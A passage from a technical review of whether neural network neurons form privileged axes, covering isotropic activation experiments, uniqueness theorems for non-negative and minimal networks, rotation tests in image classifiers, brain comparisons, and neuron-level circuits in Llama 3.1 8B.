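The new network computes the same function, but the middle matrix is now diagonal, and each neuron in the first hidden layer feeds exactly one neuron in the second.

Bird tried this on 20 image classifiers, each with two 100-neuron hidden layers. It reduced the middle matrix from 10,000 weights to 100 and changed the outputs by about 0.0008 per cent, which rounding errors can explain. Deleting the half of the neurons with the smallest entries in Λ then changed the outputs by about 4 per cent, and deleting three-quarters changed them by about 63 per cent. Bird doesn't argue that isotropic tanh is a good choice for practical networks.

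### Moving the privileged axes

The algebra shows that an elementwise function distinguishes the axes, but not that training places representations along them as a result. Bird tested whether it does in two sets of experiments in 2025.

In *The Spotlight Resonance Method*, Bird applied the activation function, tanh, along a set of perpendicular directions rotated away from the coordinate axes. If representations cluster around neurons for some reason unconnected with the activation function, this change should not affect where they cluster.

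The networks were autoencoders, which learn to reproduce their input after passing it through a narrow hidden layer, here of 10 or 24 numbers. The inputs were handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset or small photographs from CIFAR. Bird tried to remove every other source of special axes by using Gaussian starting weights, gradient descent with momentum, and no normalisation. Bird also chose reconstruction over classification because a classifier has one output coordinate per class, which might create special axes. In the smaller networks, no activation function came before the measured layer, so any clustering there had to come from how training changed the weights.

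To find clusters, Bird swept a cone through each plane spanned by two of the activation function's privileged directions and measured the share of representations inside it. The cone usually reached 26 degrees to each side. Before training, few representations fell inside the cone at any angle. After training, the share peaked at the privileged directions. A sweep along random directions found no comparable peaks, and one along the coordinate axes found only a small one.

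The clustering was also uneven. In some planes, the peak contained about 90 per cent of the images, while other planes were nearly empty, so the networks used only some of the privileged directions. When Bird replaced the perpendicular directions with a set of evenly spread ones, one more than the number of dimensions, the representations in smaller networks clustered as far from these directions as possible, while those in larger networks clustered around them.

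Bird then checked whether a privileged direction could have a meaning. Values along one hand-picked direction in a CIFAR network were negative for ships and aeroplanes and positive for frogs and horses, which Bird interpreted as a contrast between sea and sky on one side and woodland on the other. Bird concedes that such interpretations are subjective. Some other directions showed no difference between categories.

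### Removing the privileged axes

Bird (2025), in *Emergence of Quantised Representations Isolated to Anisotropic Functions*, compared ordinary tanh with its isotropic version. The two functions agree along the coordinate axes and differ only between them. Bird trained autoencoders on CIFAR with hidden layers of 18, 24 or 32 neurons, using five networks for each function and keeping everything else the same. The plots overlay all the planes spanned by two coordinate axes and show the representations that lie close to each plane.

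With ordinary tanh, the representations collapsed during training into narrow beams, most often along the axes and sometimes along the diagonals between them. As in the earlier study, this collapse happened in layers with no activation function before them. With isotropic tanh, the representations usually stayed spread out in a smooth ring. Alignment with the axes was clearer in the wider networks. In some very narrow networks, with 12 neurons, the representations seemed to lie away from the axes.

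Bird reports that the number of plotted points rose from about 2,000 to about 200,000 during training with ordinary tanh, but stayed near 2,000 with the isotropic version. The hundredfold rise overstates the change because a representation that lies along one of the 18 axes belongs to 17 of the planes and is plotted 17 times. With such repeats, the 200,000 points outnumber the training images. Even so, a rise of that size requires thousands of images with representations near the axes.

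Some isotropic networks also showed faint clusters on the axes. Bird found that random Gaussian data plotted along random axes produces similar clusters, so they are an artefact of the method. Deeper isotropic networks had stronger clusters, but these generally lay away from the axes and may reflect real groupings in the photographs.

A second comparison used leaky ReLU, which has little in common with tanh apart from acting on each coordinate separately. It also produced beams, while its isotropic version did not. In the first hidden layer, the beams mostly ran along the diagonal on which two coordinates have the same sign. Bird connects this to the function's lack of symmetry under sign flips. Leaky ReLU leaves a vector unchanged only if all its coordinates are positive, and training may move representations towards that region, which covers just one of the 262,144 possible sign patterns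 for 18 neurons. Two modified versions with sign-flip symmetry produced beams along the axes more often, as tanh does.

This explanation is less certain than the main result. The plots include a representation only if at least 75 per cent of its length lies in the plane, and a vector with 18 equal coordinates has a third of its length in the plane of any two axes. The plots would therefore leave out the representations that the explanation predicts, or show only the edges of the cluster, as Bird suggests for a similar case with tanh.

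Bird judged all these patterns by eye and reports no statistical tests. But the contrast between the two versions of tanh is large and recurs across widths and in both datasets. Together with the experiment on rotated axes, it is good evidence that the activation function causes the clustering in small autoencoders. Preliminary results also linked the clustering to less accurate reconstructions.

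## When non-negative activity or a hard task fixes the axes

An activation function makes a network's axes special, but different neurons might still produce the same Gram matrix or solve the same task. Some conditions rule this out. If activity is never negative and the responses vary enough, the Gram matrix determines the neurons up to their order. If a network has no redundant neurons, the function it computes can also determine them up to their order.

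### Inputs that excite one neuron alone

Suppose that no neuron's value can be negative, as after a ReLU, and that for each of the d neurons, some input activates only that neuron. Then any orthogonal matrix Q that keeps every input's vector non-negative can only reorder the neurons.

For each neuron j, the input that excites only that neuron has the vector teⱼ, where t is positive and eⱼ has a 1 in place j and zeros elsewhere. Q sends this vector to t times column j of Q, so no column of Q has a negative entry. Any two columns are perpendicular, so the products of their matching entries add up to zero. None of these products is negative, so they are all zero, and no row has a positive entry in both columns. Each of the d columns needs a positive entry in a row of its own, and there are only d rows, so each column has exactly one positive entry. That entry is 1 because the column has length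 1.

With two neurons whose activity cannot be negative, the points (1, 0) and (0, 1) cannot be rotated, because any rotation would make a coordinate of at least one of them negative. The points (2, 1) and (1, 2) each lie 26.6 degrees from the nearest axis, so they can be rotated by up to 26.6 degrees either way. Rotating them clockwise by the full 26.6 degrees gives (2.24, 0) and (1.79, 1.34). Neuron 2 responded to both inputs before the rotation, but afterward it responds only to the second.

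Non-negative activity also doesn't fix the axes when a neuron is silent. If neuron 2 is zero for every input, a rotation of 36.9 degrees changes each vector (v, 0) into (0.8v, 0.6v). Both neurons are now scaled copies of the original neuron 1, but the Gram matrix is unchanged and no values are negative.

### Responses that spread widely enough

With three or more neurons, the axes can be fixed even if no input excites one neuron alone. Suppose three neurons respond to six inputs, whose vectors are (0, 1, 2) and its reorderings. These inputs don't fix the axes, because a half-turn about the line through the origin and (1, 1, 1) replaces each value z by 2 − z, which keeps every value non-negative but makes each neuron most active where it used to be silent. If the vectors are instead (0, 1, 3) and its reorderings, the same half-turn replaces z by 2.67 − z, which sends 3 to −0.33. For these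 inputs, the only rotations that keep every value non-negative are those that reorder the neurons.

Dorrell, Latham and Whittington (2026) prove a general theorem of this kind in *Convex Efficient Coding*. Given a non-negative representation, they ask which other non-negative representations with the same number of neurons have the same Gram matrix. These are all rotations of the original, so they need to determine which rotations keep every value at or above zero.

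Suppose we plot two neurons' responses to each input as a point, with one neuron on each axis. Neither response can be negative, so the points lie in the quarter of the plane between the two positive axes. Now imagine a rubber band stretched around the points, and an ellipse that is centred on the average response and just touches both axes. Many ellipses fit this description, because they can be long and thin along either diagonal. If the rubber band encloses at least one of them, the neurons are fixed up to order. Seen from the origin, that ellipse spans the whole angle between the axes, so any rotation about the origin pushes part of it across an axis. Because the rubber band encloses the ellipse, at least one input's point must cross that axis too, making a response negative.

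With more neurons, the ellipse becomes an ellipsoid that touches every wall. Let m be the average response, and let F be a symmetric matrix with positive eigenvalues and with m₁², m₂², … on its diagonal. The ellipsoid is the set of points x with

(x − m)ᵀF⁻¹(x − m) = 1

Suppose a rotation produces a new neuron with the value o · x, where o has length 1. If this value is non-negative for every input, it is non-negative everywhere inside the band, including on the ellipsoid. Its smallest value there is o · m − √(oᵀFo), so

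(o · m)² ≥ oᵀFo

Over all the new neurons, the left sides of these inequalities sum to |m|², because a rotation preserves the length of m. The right sides add up to the sum of F's diagonal entries, which is also |m|². Every inequality is therefore an equality, so each new neuron reaches exactly zero somewhere on the ellipsoid. The theorem's second condition is that only the original axes can do this while staying non-negative on the data. This excludes exceptions like the half-turn of (0, 1, 2). Dorrell and colleagues also prove a simpler version with a circular cone in place of the ellipsoid, which covers (0, 1, 3) and its reorderings.

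They conjecture that the ellipsoid condition may also be necessary, but a small example shows that a network can fail it and still have fixed neurons. Take three equally frequent inputs, (1, 0), (0, 1) and (2, 2). The first two already rule out any rotation. The band meets the walls only at those two points, and the only ellipse centred on the average, (1, 1), that touches the walls there is the circle of radius 1. That circle sticks out of the band at (1, 2), so the condition fails.

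Their examples come from neuroscience. A place cell fires when an animal is in a particular place. Two place cells that respond to well-separated positions along a line pass the test. If their preferred positions are so close that their responses overlap heavily, the cells fail the test, and a rotation turns them into two cells with different response curves but the same Gram matrix.

Grid cells fire at many places, arranged in a regular lattice. They come in groups called modules, each with its own lattice spacing. Dorrell and colleagues tested two hypothetical grid cells from different modules. The pair passed unless one lattice's frequency was close to a whole-number multiple of the other's. In that case, the two cells' activity repeats in step, so some combinations of high and low values may never occur. For a failing pair, a numerical search found a rotation that kept activity non-negative.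 Real modules do not have whole-number ratios, and Dorrell and colleagues suggest that this is why each module has its own neurons. The explanation assumes that the brain's code is optimal by their criteria.

The theorem has practical limits for artificial networks. Checking conditions like these is often NP-hard, so no known method stays fast as the number of neurons grows. The theorem also requires activity that is never negative. GELU falls to about −0.17, so the axes can rotate slightly. If two neurons each respond alone at strength 1, their axes can rotate by about 10 degrees before any value falls below −0.17. At strength 5, they can rotate by about 2 degrees. The theorem does not fix the axes of gated neurons, because their values can be strongly negative.

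### The function of a minimal network

The Gram matrix is only one possible starting point. In 1992, the mathematician Héctor Sussmann asked whether a network's neurons can be worked out from its outputs. Sussmann considered tanh networks with a single hidden layer:

u(x) = a₁ tanh(w₁ · x + b₁) + … + aₙ tanh(wₙ · x + bₙ) + s

As Bioli, Gonnella and colleagues (2026), in *Irreducible Shallow Tanh Neural Networks Are a Manifold*, restate it, such a network is irreducible if it meets three conditions:

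- every neuron responds to the input (no wᵢ is zero);
- every neuron affects the output (no aᵢ is zero);
- no two neurons have the same incoming weights and bias, even after a change of sign.

Sussmann showed that a network is irreducible exactly when no smaller one computes the same function, according to Farrugia-Roberts (2023), in *Functional Equivalence and Path Connectivity of Reducible Hyperbolic Tangent Networks*. Sussmann also proved that two irreducible networks with the same outputs have the same number of neurons, and that these neurons differ only in their order and signs. An irreducible network with three hidden neurons therefore has 48 equivalent versions, from six orders and eight sign patterns.

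The proof uses the fact that tanh functions whose arguments differ by more than a sign are linearly independent, meaning that none of them equals a weighted sum of the others plus a constant. The two networks compute the same function, so their difference is zero for every input. A neuron without a partner in the other network would then need an outgoing weight of zero, which an irreducible network cannot have.

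The two functions need to agree only on some small region of inputs, because the shape of tanh on any interval determines it everywhere. Bioli and colleagues also show that if networks of a fixed width approach the function of an irreducible network of that width, their weights approach its weights, apart from order and signs. They do not say how close the functions must be for the weights to match to a given accuracy.

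Fefferman and Markel (1993), in *Recovering a Feed-Forward Net From Its Output*, extended the uniqueness result to tanh networks of any depth, but under stricter conditions. For example, no bias can be zero, and the ratio of two weights leaving the same neuron can't be a simple fraction. Randomly chosen weights meet these conditions, but trained weights may not, because they aren't random.

### From linear agreement to matching neurons

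Two separately trained networks never compute exactly the same function, so we cannot use Sussmann's theorem to match their neurons. In *Contravariance Theory*, Yamins and Nayebi ask when layers that agree up to a linear map and a shift must also match neuron by neuron. Networks A and B are weakly aligned at a layer if one affine map, E(z) = Tz + a, turns A's values z, taken just before the activation function, into B's for every input in the task, where T loses no information. They are strongly aligned if, in addition, each coordinate of A is a non-zero multiple of a distinct coordinate of B.

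Weak alignment constrains the axes when it holds at two consecutive layers with a ReLU between them, but not when it holds at only one layer, because a rotation is an affine map. Suppose A has the values z₁ and z₂ at the first layer, and B has the same values rotated by 45 degrees. The output of A's ReLUs has kinks (sudden changes of slope) along the lines z₁ = 0 and z₂ = 0, while the output of B's has kinks along the two diagonals.

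No affine map can make the next layers of A and B agree if their kinks are in different places. When z₁ passes through zero, the slope of A's next layer jumps by a multiple of w, the column of weights applied to neuron 1. An affine map with matrix T changes this jump to the same multiple of Tw. Since T loses no information, Tw is nonzero whenever w is, so the kink stays in the same place. If the next layers are weakly aligned, each kink in A must therefore coincide with a kink in B, where one of B's coordinates is zero. Two affine functions that are zero in the same places are multiples of each other, so the two coordinates match up to scale.

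This works only for neurons that the task uses. An axis is used if the inputs take its value through zero in both directions and the next layer gives it a non-zero weight. (The proof also needs each neuron's kink to be distinguishable from the others'.) Let m be the smallest number of used axes with which any network of the same general design can bring the loss down to ε. The first theorem states that if A reaches this loss and the two networks are weakly aligned at both layers, then

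share of A's neurons with an exact match in B ≥ m/d

where d is the number of neurons in A's layer. If the task needs at least 600 of 1,000 neurons, 60 per cent or more must match. The theorem also covers softplus, a smooth relative of ReLU, for which the curve of each neuron's response plays the part of the kink. GELU is a likely extension, but Yamins and Nayebi have not proved it.

A second theorem covers approximate alignment. If the mismatch at both layers is small enough, every axis the task requires matches to any chosen accuracy short of perfection. The bound contains a constant that nobody has calculated for a real network, so we can't yet use it to tell whether a given mismatch is small enough.

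### Agreement that spreads back from the last layer

These theorems assume weak alignment at hidden layers, where training doesn't directly require it. Yamins and Nayebi therefore prove another result that assumes it only at a final layer. For minimal networks, strong alignment then follows at each earlier layer in turn, as far back as the layers remain minimal. They call this "zippering". Alignment can still fail for some settings of the weights, but those settings have probability zero if the weights are drawn from a continuous distribution.

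The argument works backwards from the final layer, one layer at a time. The two networks express the same later values as different sums of ReLUs. In a minimal layer, every neuron produces a kink, or part of one, that no other neuron in that layer produces. Because the two sums are equal, each kink in one must also appear in the other, which pairs the neurons that produce them. Paired neurons have the same values up to scale, so the same step can be repeated on the layer before.

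Small errors can grow along the way. In the approximate version, the share of neurons that match to accuracy θ at an earlier layer is at least

1 − e²(L₁L₂…Lₖ)² / ((1 − θ)²d)

where e is the mismatch at the final layer and each L limits how much one backward step can enlarge it. Suppose there are ten steps, each L is 2, d is 1,000 and θ is 0.9. The bound then says nothing unless e is below about 0.003. Deep networks would need much smaller values of L, or almost perfect agreement at the end.

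Minimality is also not enough if the task is easy. The XOR task has four inputs, the pairs of 0s and 1s, and the correct output is 1 when exactly one of the pair is 1. Theiss, Saxe and colleagues (2026), in *Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks*, trained networks with two ReLU neurons on this task and found six distinct solutions. The solutions fell into two families that computed different functions and had nearly uncorrelated Gram matrices. The task fixes the function at only four inputs, whereas Sussmann's theorem requires two networks to agree over a whole region. A task with many varied inputs comes closer to meeting that condition, which is why the argument depends on hard tasks.

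### Redundant neurons

Large networks may be far from minimal. Yamins and Nayebi argue that m/d is often not tiny, even when a model has many more parameters than it needs. Their reason is that larger language models keep improving, so the added capacity must be useful. This evidence is indirect, because a wider layer can lower the loss even if a large share of its neurons is dispensable.

Pruning experiments suggest that a good share of a network's neurons are often redundant. *Spectral structural distortion reveals redundant neurons in neural networks* (2026) reports removing about half the parameters of conventional networks without loss of performance. In BERT-base, a language model from 2018, deleting about 40 per cent of the prunable units left it competitive on several tasks. *Interpreting the Effects of Quantization on LLMs* (2025) cites an earlier finding that language models can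 keep 97 per cent of their accuracy with 10 per cent of their neurons. A pruned network shows that the task can be done with fewer neurons, so at the loss it reaches, m is at most the number of neurons it keeps. If half of a layer's neurons can be removed, the theorem guarantees matches for at most half of them.

Counts of neurons that are never active vary more:

- *Interpreting the Effects of Quantization on LLMs* found consistently few in Llama, Qwen and Mistral models.
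- Dewulf, Pai and colleagues (2026), in *Aurora*, found a noticeable number in the ordinary MLP layers of open models trained with the optimiser Muon, mostly in early layers.
- In *Sparser, Faster, Lighter Transformer Language Models* (2026), a penalty that encourages sparse activity left more than 30 per cent of MLP neurons inactive over a training step of about a million tokens.

A neuron can be active and still redundant, so a low count is not evidence of minimality. *CORP* (2026) found that MLP activations in the image model DeiT-Base had an effective rank between 136 and 354 in layers of 3,072 neurons. Effective rank is roughly the number of directions that carry most of the variation. The low rank suggests a lot of overlap between neurons, though directions with little variation may still matter to the output.

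The uniqueness that Sussmann proved does not extend to redundant networks. Farrugia-Roberts shows that the weights of a redundant tanh network can move continuously between any two equivalent versions without changing the network's outputs. For example, a neuron whose outgoing weight is zero can have any incoming weights, so the network's outputs do not determine what that neuron responds to.

But redundancy doesn't make free rotation possible again. Theiss and colleagues studied the known ways to change a one-hidden-layer network's weights without changing its function, and found that they affect the neurons' responses only by adding, duplicating or rescaling neurons. For ReLU, every neuron whose contribution doesn't cancel out keeps at least one counterpart with a kink in the same place.

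The Gram matrix is less stable. Suppose that neuron 1 has the values 1, 1 and 0 for three inputs, and neuron 2 has 0, 1 and 1. The second input has a dot product of 1 with each of the others. Replacing neuron 1 with nine copies, and dividing its outgoing weights equally among them, leaves the network with the same function and the same kinds of neuron. But the second input's dot product with the first rises to 9, while its dot product with the third stays at 1. In larger cases, Theiss and colleagues found networks with identical functions and nearly uncorrelated Gram matrices. A network's function can therefore determine its kinds of neuron without determining its Gram matrix. Under certain conditions, choosing the version of the network with the smallest weights or activity makes the Gram matrix unique.

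## Experiments comparing neurons with random directions

An elementwise activation function makes a layer's axes privileged, but the layer's neurons may still be no more meaningful than random directions, and they may differ completely between training runs. Researchers have tested both possibilities, mostly in image classifiers, by rotating the vectors of trained networks and comparing the new axes with the original ones.

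### Top images and labelled concepts

Many image classifiers are convolutional networks, in which a unit is a channel. A channel is a grid of values, one for each location in the image, and the network computes every value in a channel with the same weights. The values of all the channels at one location form a vector with one coordinate per channel. Researchers rotate a layer by multiplying the vector at every location by the same orthogonal matrix.

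In 2013, Szegedy and colleagues looked at the images with the highest values on single units and at those with the highest values in random directions. The images for random directions seemed to have just as much in common. In 2017, Bau and colleagues got a different result with a method called network dissection. As Godfrey and colleagues describe it, the method uses a collection of images in which people have marked the pixels that belong to various concepts, including colours, textures, objects and scenes. For each unit, it picks out the locations where the unit's value is in the top 0.5 per cent of all its values across the collection. It then compares these locations with the pixels marked for each concept by calculating the "intersection over union":

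IoU = area covered by both / area covered by either

A unit counts as interpretable if the IoU exceeds 0.04 for some concept. As Bau and colleagues applied larger fractions of a random rotation to the fifth layer of AlexNet, an image classifier, the number of interpretable units fell.

The threshold is lenient enough that a unit can pass without being close to monosemantic. Suppose a concept covers 1 per cent of the total image area and a unit's strongest responses cover 0.5 per cent. If the two were unrelated, the IoU would be about 0.003. It reaches the threshold of 0.04 once about 12 per cent of the unit's strongest responses fall on the concept, so the other 88 per cent could be responses to other things.

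The two results are compatible. The images furthest out in almost any direction share something an observer can name, so units can't do better than random directions when judged by their top images. Network dissection can detect a difference because it fixes the concepts in advance and applies the same threshold to every direction. However, it counts a direction as uninterpretable if the property it tracks isn't on the list of concepts.

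Newer claims about how many neurons people can interpret need the same comparison. Almost none of the neurons in the last layer of InceptionV1, a classifier that much early interpretability work relied on, were easy to interpret. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an informal essay from the interpretability company Goodfire, Cammarata reports that improvements to the architecture raised the share to 99 or 100 per cent without changing the model's size or training data. The difference between the two networks is large, but it doesn't show whether the improved network's neurons are any clearer than random directions in the same layer.

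### Removing the activation function

Godfrey and colleagues used network dissection to test whether the activation function makes neurons special. They compared three classifiers trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. The first was ResNet-50, whose blocks add their result to their input, much as transformer blocks do, and then apply a ReLU to the sum. The second was a ResNet-50 they trained without this final ReLU. The third was a ConvNeXt, a more recent design that also has no activation function at that point. They rotated the blocks' outputs step by step.

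| Network | Activation function on the block's output | Interpretable units as the rotation increases |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | ReLU | Fewer |
| Modified ResNet-50 | None | About the same |
| ConvNeXt | None | More |

The contrast between the two versions of ResNet-50 is good evidence that the ReLU gives neurons their advantage, though the comparison isn't perfectly controlled. Godfrey and colleagues trained the modified network themselves but used published weights for the ordinary one, so the two may have been trained differently. They also tested only one network of each kind. Both networks without the ReLU had far fewer interpretable units whichever axes were used, so the number had less room to fall when the axes changed.

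The rise in ConvNeXt's count after rotation is surprising, because rotating arbitrary axes should make no systematic difference. A rise means that the native axes match labelled concepts less well than random ones do, so they would not be arbitrary, but they would be less useful for finding concepts. This could happen if many channels are nearly idle. Suppose that 700 of a layer's 1,000 channels hardly respond to the image. At most 300 native axes can then match a concept. After a rotation, all 1,000 axes contain a mixture of the 300 active channels, and more than 300 of them might pass a threshold as low as 0.04. The count could then rise even though no axis had become clearer.

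Inside the blocks, the share of interpretable units tended to rise with rotation in both versions of ResNet-50, even though both apply activation functions there. So a nearby activation function doesn't guarantee that neurons will match human concepts better than rotated axes do.

### Can later layers undo a rotation?

Another test of whether axes matter is to rotate them and retrain the later layers. Godfrey and colleagues took a five-layer convolutional network that classified small photographs from the CIFAR-10 dataset with about 87 per cent accuracy. They multiplied the vectors just before one of its ReLUs by a random orthogonal matrix, froze the network up to that point, and trained the later layers for another 50 passes through the data. For comparison, they did the same with random matrices that only reorder the channels and rescale them by positive factors, changes that the next layer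 can undo even after the ReLU. Over ten trials, the rotations reduced accuracy by much more.

Brown and colleagues extended the test to every layer of a similar network, which started with 92 per cent accuracy. They rotated the first layer, froze it and retrained everything after it, then did the same with the second layer, and so on through the network. The error grew as they went deeper, and was about as high as when they gave the frozen layers random weights and never trained them. Rotating a single layer also increased the error significantly, most of all in the deeper layers.

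These experiments show more than the algebra, which proves only that no matrix applied after the ReLU can undo a rotation for every possible input. The later layers could still have learned a nonlinear correction, or one that works only for photographs, but retraining didn't produce one good enough to restore the accuracy. This is probably because ReLU discards every negative value. The later layers of a trained network can do without the values it normally discards, but after a random rotation it discards different ones, including some that those layers need.

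The frozen layers could not adapt, so the experiment doesn't show that the original axes were the only good ones. It also doesn't show what the neurons represent.

### How well neurons match between training runs

Brown and colleagues also asked whether separate training runs produce the same neurons. They trained pairs of ResNet20 networks, a smaller relative of ResNet-50, on CIFAR-10 from different starting weights, at up to 32 times the original width. They then matched the neurons of the two networks one to one and calculated the average correlation between partners. In the limit of infinite width, the two networks should have the same neurons, because the randomness of the starting weights disappears. But over the widths tested, the correlation hardly changed and stayed far from 1. Except at the narrowest widths, two trained networks matched less well than two untrained ones.

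Khosla and Williams also compared ResNet20 networks trained on CIFAR-10 from different starting weights, but concluded that neurons do recur. They used soft matching, which lets one neuron partially match several others, and rotated one of the two networks by increasing amounts. The match was best on the native axes and declined gradually with rotation, in both early and late layers. They found the same pattern between ResNet20 and a different architecture, VGG16, and between networks trained on CIFAR-10 and on the related dataset CIFAR-100.

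The two studies used different baselines, and an untrained network is a poor one for this question. If nearly every neuron in an untrained network mostly tracks the image's overall brightness, any two such networks will match well no matter how their neurons are paired, and rotated axes will match about as well as native ones. Training makes the responses more varied, which can lower the correlations even if some of the new responses appear in both networks. A rotated copy of a trained network is a better baseline because it differs from the original only in its axes. The two studies' results are consistent if training produces axes that match better than chance but are far from identical. Khosla and Williams call the bases "similar (though obviously not identical)".

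The effect of a rotation is easiest to see in AlexNet's first layer. Each of its 64 channels has a filter, an 11 × 11 patch of weights for red, green and blue, which can be displayed as a small picture. Many show edges at particular angles. When Khosla and Williams applied a random rotation to the 64 filters, the edges almost disappeared. Deeper layers have no such pictures, so the evidence there depends on the matching score.

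Two networks can encode the same features and still get a low soft-matching score. *Superposition disentanglement of neural representations reveals hidden alignment* (2025) points out that different models may embed the same features in different arrangements of neurons. For example, one network might have a single neuron for dogs' faces, while another detects them from the combined activity of three neurons that also respond to other things. Soft matching would find no good match for the first network's neuron. This is a limitation when comparing features, but a low score is correct when comparing axes, because the two networks' axes do differ.

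Some other evidence that neurons match across networks is weaker than it seems. Earlier studies reordered the neurons of one wide network to fit another's, averaged the two networks' weights, and found that the result still classified images well. But Brown and colleagues found that averaging also does less damage at greater widths when the neurons aren't reordered, and even when one of the two networks is untrained. Wide networks seem to tolerate the other network's weights as a kind of noise, whether or not their neurons match.

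Part of the variation between runs seems to begin in the earliest layers. Brown and colleagues found that sharing two frozen blocks between networks was enough to make the later neurons match much better. They could also feed the output of one network's early layers into the other's later layers with less error, without a matrix to translate between them.

If networks tend towards similar axes, those axes may be useful for the task. Srivastava, Williams and colleagues tested this in *Tracing the origins of privileged axes in artificial neural networks* (2025) by training 100 versions of AlexNet and 80 of the five-layer network that Brown's group had used, all on CIFAR-10. An extra term in the loss rewarded each network for either a high or a low soft-matching score between one of its layers and the same layer of a trained reference network. For every layer tested, the networks rewarded for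 high scores were more accurate (p < 0.0001), and the gap was wider for deeper layers.

This is limited evidence about axes because the soft-matching score also depends on the geometry of a representation. A network can lower its score by failing to encode information that the reference network encodes, which would reduce accuracy even if the axes were irrelevant. A network rewarded for matching also gets extra guidance from one that can already do the task. A fairer test would compare networks trained to match the reference with networks trained to match a rotated copy of it, since the two targets would differ only in their axes.

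### Comparisons with the brain

The same methods can compare artificial networks with brains. In *Privileged representational axes in biological and artificial neural networks*, Khosla, Srivastava and colleagues (2025) examined recordings from several brain systems and convolutional networks trained on natural stimuli. They found that representational axes were consistent between individuals, between networks with different architectures and training objectives, and between brain systems and networks trained on stimuli for the same sense. They also report that these axes have advantages, such as needing fewer active neurons and less wiring. The abstract gives no effect sizes, so it doesn't show how strong the agreement is.

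Functional MRI measures activity in voxels, small blocks of tissue that each contain a great many neurons, so an axis in brain-scan data is usually a voxel rather than a neuron. *Contravariance Theory* summarises the earlier work of Khosla's group as finding aligned responses in "single units, filters, or voxels". A voxel can have a consistent meaning if neighbouring neurons respond to similar things, but that meaning applies to a patch of cortex, not to a single cell.

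A measure that is sensitive to axes can also distinguish networks that other measures can't. Khosla and Williams compared four image classifiers, two convolutional networks and two that were wholly or partly transformers, with brain scans of four people who had each looked at the same 1,000 photographs three times. When they used linear regression to predict the brain's responses, all four classifiers looked about equally good, and the predictions ranked similarly across three visual pathways. Soft matching favoured the convolutional networks in the ventral pathway, which supports object recognition. All four classifiers also matched that pathway better than the other two, which is plausible for networks trained to recognise objects. This comparison between networks doesn't show that any network's native axes match the brain better than rotated ones.

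Robinson and Bonner (2025), in *What governs the emergence of brain-like specialized neurons in artificial neural networks?*, did make that comparison, using one person from the same collection of scans. They fitted a regression that predicts the activity of each voxel from a network's coordinates, kept the coordinates with the largest weights and fitted the regression again. If a small share of the coordinates predicts the scans well, the useful information must be concentrated in those coordinates. They repeated the procedure with ten random rotations and with the principal components, which concentrate as much of the variation as possible in the first few axes. They then calculated

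specialisation = (native − random) / (principal components − random)

where each term summarises how well the selected coordinates predicted the scans. A score of 0 means that the native axes are no better than random ones, and 1 means that they are as good as the principal components.

The networks included convolutional models and vision transformers, which divide a picture into patches and process them like tokens. In some of the transformers, the coordinates scored about as high as the principal components, even though no activation function acts on the layers' outputs. A transformer trained to match images with captions, or trained without labels, had more specialised coordinates than one of the same design trained to classify ImageNet photographs.

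So an activation function at the layer's output can't be the only cause of special axes, although it seemed decisive in Godfrey's ResNets. Robinson and Bonner suggest that the optimiser may be responsible, since common optimisers keep separate running averages for each weight. That would fit the result for the modified ResNet-50. Godfrey and colleagues trained it using gradient descent with momentum, which favours no axis, and its native axes had no advantage. But neither study varied the optimiser, and the explanation doesn't account for a ConvNeXt whose native axes did worse than random ones.

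Specialisation in this sense also doesn't imply interpretability. A few coordinates could predict the scans well because they contain most of the layer's variation, even if none of them tracks a recognisable feature. The scans also came from only one person, so the results may not hold for other people.

### Neurons in language-model circuits

In language models, the most direct comparison between vectors with and without an activation function is inside the MLP. Arora and colleagues compared MLP activations, which are the neurons' values, with MLP outputs, which the matrix W₂ computes from those values. The neurons affect the rest of the model only through these outputs, so the activations and outputs are two representations of the same contribution.

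The experiment used Llama 3.1 8B and the standard verb-agreement test, which has four types of sentence. One type includes "The parents are" and "The parent is". In another, "The secretaries near the cars" should continue with "have", and "The secretary near the cars" should continue with "has". For each type, the experiment used 300 pairs of openings to find the important coordinates and another 40 pairs to test them. The measure of success, m, is the model's score for the correct verb form minus its score for the wrong one.

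To rank the coordinates, Arora and colleagues estimated how much each one contributes to m:

attribution = (difference in its value between the two openings) × (rate at which m changes with its value)

The rate itself varies with the coordinate's value. A method called integrated gradients therefore averages it over several steps between the two values, ten in this case. The coordinates with the highest attributions form the circuit. The researchers then held everything else at its average and calculated

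faithfulness = (m with the circuit − m with nothing) / (m of the full model − m with nothing)

where "nothing" means that every coordinate under study is at its average. If the full model prefers the right verb by 5 points, the circuit alone by 4.5, and a model with nothing kept by 0, the faithfulness is 0.9. They also did the reverse, holding only the circuit at its average. A complete circuit should leave almost nothing of the model's preference in that case.

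Circuits of MLP activations were about 100 times smaller than circuits of MLP outputs that worked equally well. The gap was about the same size in the smaller model Gemma 2 2B, and Gemma 2 9B also had much smaller circuits with activations. In Llama, circuits built from the learned directions of sparse autoencoders trained on MLP outputs were still somewhat smaller than circuits of neurons. The researchers closed this second gap with a different attribution method, RelP, which approximates each nonlinear step by a linear one that is exact for the current input. With RelP, about 200 neurons gave nearly perfect results in both tests, counting the same neuron at two tokens as two. The model has 458,752 neurons for every token, with 14,336 in each of its 32 layers.

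Arora and colleagues suggest that the activations do better because the activation function gives them a privileged basis, which the outputs lack. The structure of the MLP makes this plausible. W₂ turns each neuron's value into a vector with 4,096 coordinates, so a single important neuron changes nearly all of the output's coordinates. If the output's axes are arbitrary, no small group of those coordinates can replace the neuron.

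The two vectors also differ in width, which may explain the activations' advantage even if the activation function played no part. A wider layer has room for more specialised neurons, each of which writes to the output along its own direction, so the activations offer more directions to choose from. Greater width doesn't automatically make circuits smaller, though. If a task involved the same share of the coordinates in both vectors, the activations would need 3.5 times as many, not a hundredth as many. In Gemma 2 2B, autoencoders with about 65,000 directions didn't give significantly sparser circuits than those with about 16,000. This suggests that the number of directions alone doesn't matter much, at least at those sizes, which counts somewhat against the explanation.

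The attribution method may also explain part of the gap. With integrated gradients, the highest attributions among the MLP outputs came almost entirely from the last two layers, while those among the activations were spread more evenly through the model. RelP made circuits of MLP outputs more faithful too. The figure of 100 therefore depends on a method that ranks some coordinates poorly.

A rotated control would help separate these explanations, but Arora and colleagues don't report one. It would multiply each layer's activations by a random orthogonal matrix and search for circuits among the rotated coordinates, keeping the width, information and attribution method the same. The rotated circuits would very probably be larger, because each neuron's effect would be spread over 14,336 coordinates. The size of the increase would show how much of the gap comes from the axes. Without this control,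 the experiment is strong evidence that a few neurons are enough for the task, but weaker evidence about why the outputs need so many more coordinates.

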